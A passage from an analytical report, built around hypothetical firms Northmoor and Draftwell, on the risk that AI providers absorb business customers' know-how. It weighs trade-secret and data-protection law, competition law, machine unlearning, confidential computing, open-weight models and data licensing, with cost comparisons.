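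Dinneen and Vagle suspect that most of the value in a company's prompts lies in ordinary knowledge that is useful in combination and in context, but trade-secret law protects only value that comes from secrecy. If every insurer knows that oak swells slowly, Northmoor can't claim that fact as a trade secret, even if its handlers apply it cleverly.

AI companies have had trouble with the same rules. When California required them to publish summaries of their training data, xAI argued that this would expose its trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law because xAI had not identified any dataset, or any way of preparing one, that differed from its competitors'. xAI also sued OpenAI over secrets that former xAI employees had allegedly taken. A judge dismissed that case because xAI had not connected the alleged theft to anything OpenAI itself had done, according to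 Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. An insurer will find it very difficult to get past this stage if a company that builds AI models can't.

### Getting a secret out of a trained model

If Draftwell did win, the judge would have to decide what to do about the model. Training on the algorithm slightly changed a great many of the model's weights, and training on everything else changed the same ones, so the algorithm can't be deleted like a file in a database.

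The surest way to remove the algorithm is to retrain the model without it. Pierce and Phemester quote estimates of $78 million for the original training of OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper methods, called machine unlearning. A common one reverses training on the unwanted text, adjusting the weights so that the model is less likely to predict it, while training normally on other material to preserve the model's other abilities. The adjustment must be strong enough to remove the text without making the model worse at programming in general.

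*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods sacrifice some practicality, completeness or robustness. Researchers still can't guarantee that a model has forgotten something, and they have trouble making the forgetting carry over from one language to another. A model that no longer recited Draftwell's algorithm when asked in English might still do so when asked in German. Pierce and Phemester add that people have partly recovered supposedly unlearned material. A provider could instead filter the algorithm out of the model's answers, but the model would still contain it.

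Northmoor would have a harder time, because it would want the model to lose a skill, and the method removes specific text. The provider could try to make the model forget all forty thousand corrections, but the model might still date water stains just as well, especially if it had learned the same thing from other insurers' files. The provider would also have to decide which parts of the skill belonged to Northmoor, and the survey lists deciding what a model should forget as one of the field's unsolved problems.

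A judge could order the provider to delete the whole model. Pierce and Phemester point to Everalbum, a photo-app company that the US Federal Trade Commission required to delete models it had trained on improperly obtained biometric data. Dinneen and Vagle think a court is unlikely to go that far with a leading general model, because the harm to its users would be disproportionate. They expect a court might order the provider to pay royalties instead. Northmoor would then receive some money, but its rivals would keep using its methods. Deletion would be more realistic if the provider had put the corrections only into a special version for insurers.

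The best time to get a court order is before training. Providers generally collect data first and train on it later, and until then they can still delete a customer's files. American courts can act against misappropriation that is only threatened. Pierce and Phemester say that in Waymo's lawsuit against Uber over self-driving cars, the court accepted that mixing Waymo's designs into Uber's engineering would do irreparable harm, the kind of harm that justifies an early order. But Draftwell would have to discover the provider's plan within weeks, and it has little chance of discovering it at all.

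### Data protection and the people in the files

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, and Britain kept very similar rules after it left the EU. Most of the duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A "processor" handles the data for the controller and must follow the controller's documented instructions.

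Northmoor is the controller of the personal data in the kitchen-floor claim, including the policyholder's name, address and photographs. The vendor is its processor. The cloud company and the AI provider normally act as further processors, and the vendor needs Northmoor's authorisation to use them. If either fails to meet its data-protection duties, the vendor remains fully liable to Northmoor. This gives Northmoor much more control over the chain of suppliers than it has under the provider's contract.

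#### If the provider uses the data for itself

A processor that decides to use the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. The provider could therefore be a processor when its model assesses the claim and a controller if it later trained a general model on the same claim. For that training, the provider would need its own legal ground, would generally have to inform the policyholder, and could not rely on Northmoor's instructions to justify it.

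Some uses are hard to classify. A provider that reads a sample of answers to check that the claims tool works is probably still serving Northmoor, but it is serving itself if it uses the sample to design its next model. Anthropic's data processing addendum allows it to process personal data to verify the quality of its services, and the two uses could easily become hard to tell apart under that heading.

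If Northmoor joined a programme that let a provider train on claims, it would need a legal ground for handing over its policyholders' data, and it couldn't supply that ground by agreeing on their behalf.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that AI developers can sometimes rely on their "legitimate interests" instead of asking for consent to use personal data. They must show that they need the data for a lawful purpose and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Regulators will also consider what those people could reasonably expect. For example, a policyholder who reports a burst pipe is unlikely to expect an AI company to train on photographs of the kitchen.

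The board also said that a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant, which regulators have to judge case by case. The fact that a model consists only of weights does not make it anonymous. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine the developer or order it to erase the data. If that isn't enough, they can order the developer to erase the model, provided this is proportionate.

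King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, doubt that such rules can work well and call the GDPR "fundamentally incompatible" with how developers build foundation models. The GDPR gives people the right to correct or delete their data, for instance, but they have almost no way to do either once a model has been trained on it. The paper is about consumer products, but a policyholder who asked Northmoor to erase a claim would have the same problem if a provider had already trained a model on it.

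#### What the GDPR leaves out

The GDPR protects the policyholder, who can complain to a regulator and seek compensation for harm. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches, which gives a large provider good reason not to exploit claims files. Northmoor benefits from that deterrent, but the GDPR exists to protect individuals, so Northmoor could not expect to use it to recover the value of its handlers' judgement.

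The deterrent also disappears if the provider lawfully removes everything that could identify anyone. The remaining information is no longer personal data, but it could still include the handler's reason for cutting the payment, which is what a rival insurer would want.

The GDPR protects Draftwell even less. Its code describes how to export a drawing and contains no personal data, apart from the occasional engineer's name in a comment. The record of which engineer typed what is personal data, so the engineers have rights over it. The GDPR doesn't cover the algorithm, so a provider could train on it and still comply.

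### American competition law

A provider with a strong enough position might not need to hide anything, because it could tell Draftwell to let it train on the code or lose access to the model. Dinneen and Vagle argue that US antitrust law would not help Draftwell then. The Sherman Act, the main federal statute, forbids a monopolist to shut out its rivals but allows it to demand harsh terms from its customers. American courts would treat the demand as part of the provider's freedom to choose its business partners. The exception would be a demand that helped to shut out other AI providers, such as a clause that stopped Draftwell from using any other company's model.

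Suppose Draftwell gives in, and two years later the provider launches a competing design tool. Courts generally regard a new competitor as good for the market. To win, Draftwell would have to show a dangerous probability that the provider would monopolise design software. The provider's power over AI models would not be enough by itself. Dinneen and Vagle think the case would be somewhat stronger if the provider kept demanding data from Draftwell after becoming its rival.

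Dinneen and Vagle call this a catch-22, because the provider isn't yet a competitor when it demands the data, and once it becomes one, it is merely competing. Some state laws, including California's Unfair Competition Law, can apply earlier, but their remedies are weak, and Dinneen and Vagle doubt that a state court would make a provider give up a model.

Northmoor has an even weaker claim. The provider is unlikely to enter insurance, so the harm would come from other insurers becoming better at their work, which antitrust law does not prohibit.

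### Exploitation under European law

EU law goes further, because a dominant company can break it just by exploiting its customers. The treaty rule against abuse of dominance mentions unfair prices and "other unfair trading conditions", and British law has an equivalent. If a dominant provider required Draftwell to hand over its code in exchange for access, that could be an unfair trading condition.

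The closest precedent concerns consumers. In 2019 Germany's competition authority ordered Facebook to stop combining users' data from different services and websites without their voluntary consent. It treated the terms that allowed this as an abuse of Facebook's dominance. In 2023 the EU's highest court confirmed that a competition authority can take data-protection rules into account when judging whether such terms are abusive. This precedent would be more useful to Northmoor, whose files are full of personal data, than to Draftwell.

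Either firm would first have to prove that the provider was dominant, which would be difficult now because several providers compete and their positions change quickly. A provider would look more dominant if it stayed well ahead for several years and customers accepted terms they had previously refused.

Dinneen and Vagle expect little from EU law because proceedings take years and often end in voluntary commitments that the authorities enforce poorly. The Commission's case over Amazon's use of sellers' data took almost three and a half years from formal opening to settlement, and a startup that depended on one model might not survive that long.

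#### Does the Digital Markets Act cover AI?

The Digital Markets Act was meant to be quicker, because it sets rules in advance for designated gatekeepers. One of these rules turns Amazon's promise to its sellers into a duty for all gatekeepers, which may not use non-public data from their business users to compete with those users. This is very close to what Draftwell wants from its AI provider.

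But the law does not list AI services among those it covers, as Dinneen and Vagle pointed out in August 2026. It can cover an AI model only as part of a listed service, such as a search engine, a virtual assistant or a cloud service. The designation of Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in December may therefore matter, since both companies sell access to models. If regulators treat that access as part of the cloud service, Microsoft could not build its own claims software using what Northmoor's vendor sends through Azure.

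The designation doesn't make OpenAI or Anthropic a gatekeeper, so it wouldn't help Draftwell, which buys directly from its provider. The duty also doesn't cover Northmoor's main worry, that a shared model could help other insurers. The duty stops a gatekeeper from competing with its own business users, and Microsoft wouldn't be competing with Northmoor by providing such a model.

### Proposals for new rules

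Dinneen and Vagle want lawmakers to prepare for the problem without assuming it already exists. One of their four proposals, more openness about training data and outside audits of it, would make it easier for customers to prove their claims. The other three would change what customers can negotiate for, what providers may do, and the consequences of a breach.

#### Letting customers compare contracts

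Only the provider knows which customers have negotiated better protection. Dinneen and Vagle propose a "safe harbor" that would let companies share their data-protection terms without fear of an antitrust claim. They compare it to a 1984 law that let American chip makers cooperate on early research. They also report that AI labs have given customers better terms after other customers' terms became known.

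This exemption would help Draftwell more than a large bank. Big financial firms already worked together on Anthropic's new safeguards, and the US government's stricter wording is public, so a small software company could ask for the same if it knew where to find it. The main danger is that competitors who meet to compare contracts might also discuss prices, so the exemption would have to cover data terms only. It would also need to override any clause that keeps a contract's terms confidential, because otherwise Draftwell could still be sued for breach of contract. Even then, knowing what others got is of little use to a customer that has to accept the provider's terms anyway.

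#### A duty borrowed from telephone law

Telephone companies inevitably learn whom their customers call and how often. Section 222 of the US Communications Act requires them, with some exceptions, to get the customer's approval before using this information for purposes beyond providing the service, such as marketing. Dinneen and Vagle suggest that AI providers should similarly need a customer's express consent before exploiting information derived from that customer's use of a model.

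The telephone rule is a useful comparison because it covers the amount, type and destination of a customer's calls, rather than what was said. AI contracts mostly protect content, so they are weakest on this kind of information. A statutory duty would also still apply if the provider changed its terms, and lawmakers could extend it to companies such as Northmoor that use the model through a vendor.

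However, the telephone rule allows carriers to use aggregate information with customers' identities removed. Local telephone companies that do so must offer the same information to others on reasonable terms. If lawmakers copied the exception for aggregates, a provider could still count how many insurers upload photographs of damaged floors and decide to build a claims tool. If they also copied the duty to share, Northmoor's vendor could ask for the same figures. That might be fairer than banning the analysis, though it would give the figures to the vendor's other competitors too.

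Consent is a more serious weakness. Dinneen and Vagle worry most about a provider so powerful that customers have to accept its terms, and such a provider could include consent in those terms. The duty would need a further rule against refusing service to customers who don't consent. It would also need exceptions for detecting abuse and keeping the service running.

#### Fixed damages

Northmoor would struggle to prove how much it lost from other insurers getting better at assessing floors. With statutory damages, it wouldn't need to, because the law sets a sum for each violation. If that sum were £1,000 for each correction, the provider would owe £40 million for misusing all forty thousand, whatever the harm to Northmoor. Dinneen and Vagle suggest that states could add statutory damages to their trade-secret laws, and they also mention punitive damages for breaches of data-sharing terms.

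Higher damages do little to deter a breach that is unlikely to be discovered. With the one-in-fifty chance of discovery in the earlier example, tripling a £100 million bill raises the expected cost from £2 million to £6 million, which is still less than the £10 million the provider hoped to gain. Raising the chance of discovery to one in five, with the bill still at £100 million, makes the expected cost £20 million.

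Large fixed sums can also punish mistakes too harshly. If a faulty filter let a week of business traffic into a training set, a provider could owe billions for an error that helped no one. Even if OpenAI survived that, a smaller competitor might not, and customers need those competitors to bargain. Lawmakers could limit the fixed sums to deliberate misuse, although Northmoor would then have to prove that the misuse was deliberate.

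#### The case for waiting

Dinneen and Vagle warn that early rules could stifle innovation. Nobody has yet shown that a provider broke its contract by training a general model on a business customer's content. A broad ban on learning from customers could block useful products along with harmful ones. In the dispute over Anthropic's storage rule, competition worked faster than a regulator probably would have.

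An early law written around today's separate training runs might not fit models that learn continuously from use. It might also burden new providers more than established ones, which can afford large legal departments.

But waiting carries a risk that is unusual in competition policy. A court can order a cartel to repay customers it overcharged, but if a model has absorbed Draftwell's algorithm, nobody can yet reliably remove it, and rivals may have been using it for years by the time a court rules. This is a good reason to begin with the measures that would do least harm if the fear proves unfounded. Providers that keep their promises would lose little from a law that let customers compare terms or required providers to record where their training data came from. They would have more reason to object to a broad duty with heavy damages, and lawmakers could draft one much better after a few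 years of such records.

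## How firms limit what they give away

Some companies have acted without waiting for new laws. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* described large firms that were demanding new guarantees from AI providers or using their models less.

### Who has restricted what

Nvidia lets its staff use Anthropic's Fable for less sensitive work, such as open-source software, and uses its own Nemotron models for jobs like monitoring its supply chain, according to 李's *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用，微软借机争夺企业客户*, a detailed Chinese summary of the report. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that works mainly for the US government, barred employees from using Fable on its proprietary cybersecurity software. Palantir stopped offering Fable through its platform and asked Anthropic for an irrevocable promise of zero data retention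 (ZDR).

Two of these three firms sell an alternative. Nvidia makes the chips that companies buy to run models themselves, and Palantir sells software for doing so. Microsoft was also pitching isolated cloud environments to worried customers, according to Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026). It offered at least one large firm a system that runs entirely on private servers, for millions of dollars over several years. In October, Hale (2026) reported in *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* that the two companies, which both develop competing models, wanted to rely less on outside AI.

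Examples from customers with nothing to sell are more informative. 李 describes a large American utility that stopped testing Fable for its core power infrastructure because Anthropic would not make an irrevocable promise of zero data retention. The utility still uses Anthropic's products in finance and human resources. The drug company Novo Nordisk lets staff give Claude public and generic material but no proprietary data. Northrop Grumman, which makes weapons and aircraft, has long run open-weight models on servers with no internet connection.

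None of these accounts reports that a company caught a provider misusing its data, so they are evidence that companies fear misuse, not that it has happened. The utility and Palantir wanted a promise that would still hold if the provider changed its terms, and Anthropic's June rule had shown that terms could change. Palantir did get access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with ZDR, but OpenAI's standard terms allow the company to exclude particular models from ZDR if it gives notice.

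It is much harder to tell how common such limits are. In a 2023 survey of 2,600 security and privacy professionals in 12 countries, the network company Cisco found that 63% of their organisations limited what data staff could enter into generative AI tools, and 27% had banned the tools at least temporarily. This suggests that limits on data were already normal before anyone accused the labs of taking companies' know-how, though Cisco sells security products and the survey predates the current models and the dispute over retention.

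### Four ways to keep know-how in

Companies have begun to call their efforts "sovereign AI", a term once used for governments. Forlini explains that it can mean anything from owning the chips to downloading an open model and running it in a rented cloud. Few companies could control every layer, and Northmoor doesn't need to, but it does need to know which danger each measure addresses.

| Measure | Protects against | Costs | Leaves exposed |
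|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping prompts, tests and memory in the firm's own systems | Lock-in, and a provider holding the whole collection | Some engineering, and the loss of convenient built-in features | Everything in each request |
| Sending sensitive work to a different model | The main provider seeing that work | Sorting the work, and often a weaker model | Work that someone sorts wrongly, and know-how in "ordinary" work |
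| Running an open-weight model on owned or rented machines | The provider's learning, and its changes of terms | Machines, engineers and a lag in capability | The hosting company if the machines are rented, and intruders |
| Confidential computing | The machine's operator and its staff | A small slowdown and a narrower choice of hosts | Physical attacks, flawed software, and the timing and size of requests |

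The first measure is cheap and worth taking whatever else a company does, but it protects secrets less than it seems to. If Northmoor stores its forty thousand corrections on its own servers but its claims tool includes ten of them in every prompt, the provider still receives them, ten at a time. Tests are easier to protect, because Northmoor has to send the model only the questions. It can keep the handlers' answers on its own servers and mark the model's responses there.

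The second measure depends on knowing which work is sensitive. Booz Allen can single out one piece of software. Northmoor could single out fraud investigations, but its skill at dating water damage shows up in thousands of routine kitchen claims that nobody would mark as secret. And if the other model belongs to another provider, that provider receives the sensitive work instead.

Neither measure hides how much a company uses a model, or when. Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises this metadata and does not train models on it, according to *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* in Tom's Hardware. If Northmoor ran an open model on its own servers, neither company would receive anything.

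### Confidential computing

Confidential computing, which Tetali proposed for OpenAI's safety scanner, can also protect a whole model service, for example if Northmoor rents machines from a hosting company it doesn't fully trust.

The processor's manufacturer has built a secret key into it. When the host starts the model software, the processor computes a fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key traceable to the manufacturer. Northmoor's system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it approved. If they match, Northmoor's system and the model software agree on an encryption key, and Northmoor sends the claim. The processor encrypts the model software's memory and the data passing between the processor and the AI chip. It also blocks the host's other software from reading either, so the host's engineers can't read the plumber's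 report, although they can still switch the machine off.

This protection slows the model only slightly. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chip for Phala Network, which sells confidential computing, Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests to a language model, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data as it moves to and from the AI chip. A large model spends much longer calculating than moving data, so the delay matters less. The H100 is no longer new, but the explanation should hold for its successors.

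The arrangement has weaknesses that encryption alone doesn't fix. A matching fingerprint proves that the approved program is running but not that the program is safe, so someone has to read the code and confirm that it doesn't copy prompts into a log. The host can also still see when requests arrive and roughly how long they are, and could use this to work out that a storm had hit Northmoor's customers.

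Physical access is the most serious problem. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone who can open up a server extract the keys its processors use to prove they are genuine. The equipment cost less than $1,000. A dishonest host could use those keys to make an unprotected machine look protected. Chip makers generally say they don't guarantee that their designs will withstand physical attacks. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a curious employee or a hacker who gets into the host's network, but less well against a dishonest host.

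The same technique would stop a customer from copying a closed model's weights, so a provider could use it to install the model on the customer's own server. 李 says that Northrop Grumman already runs some outside suppliers' models on its own servers, but does not say how those suppliers protect them. For a company like Draftwell, which needs the strongest models for coding, this would be better than any of the other measures. But providers would have to trust customers who have the machine in their own building and unlimited time to take it apart.

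### How far open-weight models trail

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best hosted one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap with an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. A company that won't use Chinese models therefore has to accept a lag of about six months.

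Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and gets a similar answer, an average lag of four months since January 2026. Neither figure tells Northmoor how an open model would do on its claims, and there are reasons to expect worse:

- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. Northmoor's claims are a private test.
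- The lag varies by field. In cybersecurity it is six to seven months, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
- The comparison covers only public models. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept to themselves.

The difference is greater on longer tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can therefore complete tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If a closed model can complete a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours, an open one can complete a task that takes about seven. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, concludes that either kind is adequate for tasks under eight hours. But these estimates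 count a task as within a model's ability if it succeeds half the time, which isn't reliable enough for Northmoor's claims department. At the reliability Northmoor needs, both kinds of model can handle only much shorter tasks.

A lag of a few months matters only if the newer model does something the customer needs. If Fable 5.1 assessed burst pipes well enough in September, a model of the same quality will be good enough in December. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread in repetitive automation for similar reasons. It also predicts that closed labs will pull ahead in at least one area, possibly by training directly on users' feedback. If that happens, a company that doesn't share its corrections would miss out on what the labs learn from other users' corrections.

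Businesses still use open models much less than closed ones, judging by 2025 figures that put the open-model share at 11% (Menlo Ventures) and about 25% by December (OpenRouter). Both figures predate Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, and they largely leave out models that companies run privately, which matter most here.

### What Northmoor should do

Northmoor's choice between the hosted model and an open one depends on volume, staff and how well the open model does the work. Suppose it handles 200,000 claims a year and its claims tool processes 400,000 tokens per claim, nearly all of them text that the model reads. As before, the hosted model costs £1 million a year and saves £3 million. Suppose an open model saves a tenth less, or £2.7 million.

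If Northmoor bought its own machines, they would have to process about 11,000 tokens a second during working hours. This estimate assumes that one server with eight AI chips can do this and that Northmoor buys a second as a backup and for storms. The two servers, at £400,000 each and used for four years, would cost £200,000 a year, plus £60,000 for electricity and space. Northmoor would also need three more engineers at £120,000 each, because somebody has to be available when the system fails.

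The firm could instead hire one engineer and pay a hosting company to run the open model. In September, Mozilla found that an open model scored two points below Fable 5 on a common index and cost 30% of Fable 5's list price, so we can assume a fee of £300,000. Under either option, the firm would spend the same £600,000 on switching as before, here spread over four years.

| Per year | Hosted closed model | Open model at a hosting company | Open model on own machines |
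|---|---|---|---|
| Saving on claims work | £3.00m | £2.70m | £2.70m |
| Fees or machines | £1.00m | £0.30m | £0.26m |
| Extra engineers | – | £0.12m | £0.36m |
| Switching cost | – | £0.15m | £0.15m |
| Net gain | £2.00m | £2.13m | £1.93m |

On these assumptions, processing every claim on its own premises would cost Northmoor £70,000 a year more than staying with its provider, or 35p a claim. That is a low price if its methods are worth anything to a rival. Using the hosting company would cost less than processing claims in-house, and confidential computing would add only £21,000 if the host passed on the cost of a 7% slowdown. The hosting company with confidential computing is probably Northmoor's best option, provided it accepts protection against the host's staff but not against a host that tampers with its own machines.

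The result depends on the open model's quality. If it saved as much as the closed one, running it in-house would leave Northmoor £230,000 a year better off than staying with the closed one. If it saved a fifth less, instead of a tenth less, Northmoor would be £370,000 a year worse off. Northmoor should therefore spend its first month testing the open model on old claims rather than pricing servers. Volume also matters, because with half as many claims Northmoor would still need both servers and all three engineers, and running its own model would leave it £420,000 a year worse off than staying.

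Those fixed costs also make it expensive to protect only the sensitive work. Suppose 20,000 of the claims involve suspected fraud, and Northmoor runs an open model for those alone, with one server and two engineers. It would be about £300,000 a year worse off than if it sent them to the provider, before any switching cost. Having handlers assess them without a model would cost it only £200,000. Splitting work as Nvidia does would cost an insurer far more than it costs Nvidia, which already develops a model and employs the people to run it.

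### Selling know-how on purpose

The labs also openly ask for know-how. The Information reported that by December 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing licences for specialised data on subjects such as genomics, and that OpenAI's staff had spoken to the diagnostics company Revvity and the accounting-software company Xero. A year later, the labs wanted more data from financial services, biotech and energy firms, and found it hard to get (The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data*).

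PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) reports that three US companies (a major financial services firm, a large utility and a business software company) each turned down a request for data because they feared helping to train a future competitor. A bank's records of lending decisions, like Northmoor's corrections, are valuable because they show what experienced people decided in real cases.

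Most known prices for data come from AI companies' deals with publishers and websites. *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)* lists $250 million over five years from OpenAI to News Corp, and $60 million a year from Google to Reddit. These prices are a poor guide to what a bank should charge, because anyone could already read most of what Reddit sold. Quartz (2026) describes a shift from flat fees towards payment by use and shares of revenue. That suits news articles, because the AI company can count how often its system fetches them, but there are no fetches to count once a model has learned how a bank judges loans.

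OpenAI has also discussed payments in the other direction. Efrati reports in *OpenAI Plans to Take a Cut of Customers’ AI-Aided Discoveries* that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, talked at Davos about "value sharing", in which OpenAI would take a cut of discoveries, such as new drugs, that customers make with its models. A provider with a stake in a customer's drug would have a reason not to help that customer's rivals. It would also see more of the research, a point Kahn made about charging for results.

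A firm that sells data faces Arrow's paradox in its original form, because the lab will want to examine the forty thousand corrections before it pays. Confidential computing could help by letting the lab's software score the data inside a sealed machine that releases only the score.

*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) identifies other ways data differs from ordinary goods. Several buyers can use the same data at once, and its value depends on the context in which they use it. Using data can also spoil it through contamination, which is why the ARC Prize Foundation kept its private questions away from Fable 5. Northmoor should likewise keep its tests private, even if it sells everything else.

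#### When selling beats withholding

Refusing to sell protects a firm only from losses that it would otherwise have avoided. Northmoor should sell if

payment + its own benefit from a better model > (1 − *q*) × *L*

where *L* is what it would lose if rivals acquired its skill, and *q* is the chance that they will acquire it anyway.

Suppose *L* is £5 million, a lab offers £1.5 million, and Northmoor expects no benefit of its own. If there is an 80% chance that the lab will get the same skill elsewhere, selling costs Northmoor £1 million in expected losses, so it should accept. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss is £2.5 million, so it should refuse. At 70%, the expected loss equals the offer.

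PYMNTS says that the labs are looking for ways to acquire expertise without asking companies for data. They can already pay recruitment companies such as Mercor to find professionals who will write examples and mark models' answers. If a lab can hire retired claims handlers for £800,000 to teach a model to date a water stain, it won't pay Northmoor £1.5 million for its corrections. But *q* is then close to one, so Northmoor should take almost any payment it can get. The data-sharing model of Taitler and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Banks are in the stronger bargaining position only while former bankers can't supply the same expertise.

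If ten insurers have similar records and each expects another to sell, they all have a reason to sell first, while the data is still new to the lab. They might all be better off if nobody sold, but agreeing not to sell could break competition law. Northmoor would also need a legal ground for handing over its policyholders' personal data, and establishing one might delay it while a rival with cleaner records signed a deal.

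Draftwell should be much more reluctant. Its buyer could become its competitor, and a lab could not get its one original algorithm by hiring retired engineers, so *L* is large and *q* is small. If it sold at all, it should ask the provider to agree not to launch a design tool for some years. Competition authorities might object to such a broad promise, but Draftwell would know at once if the provider broke it, which would never be true of a promise about training.
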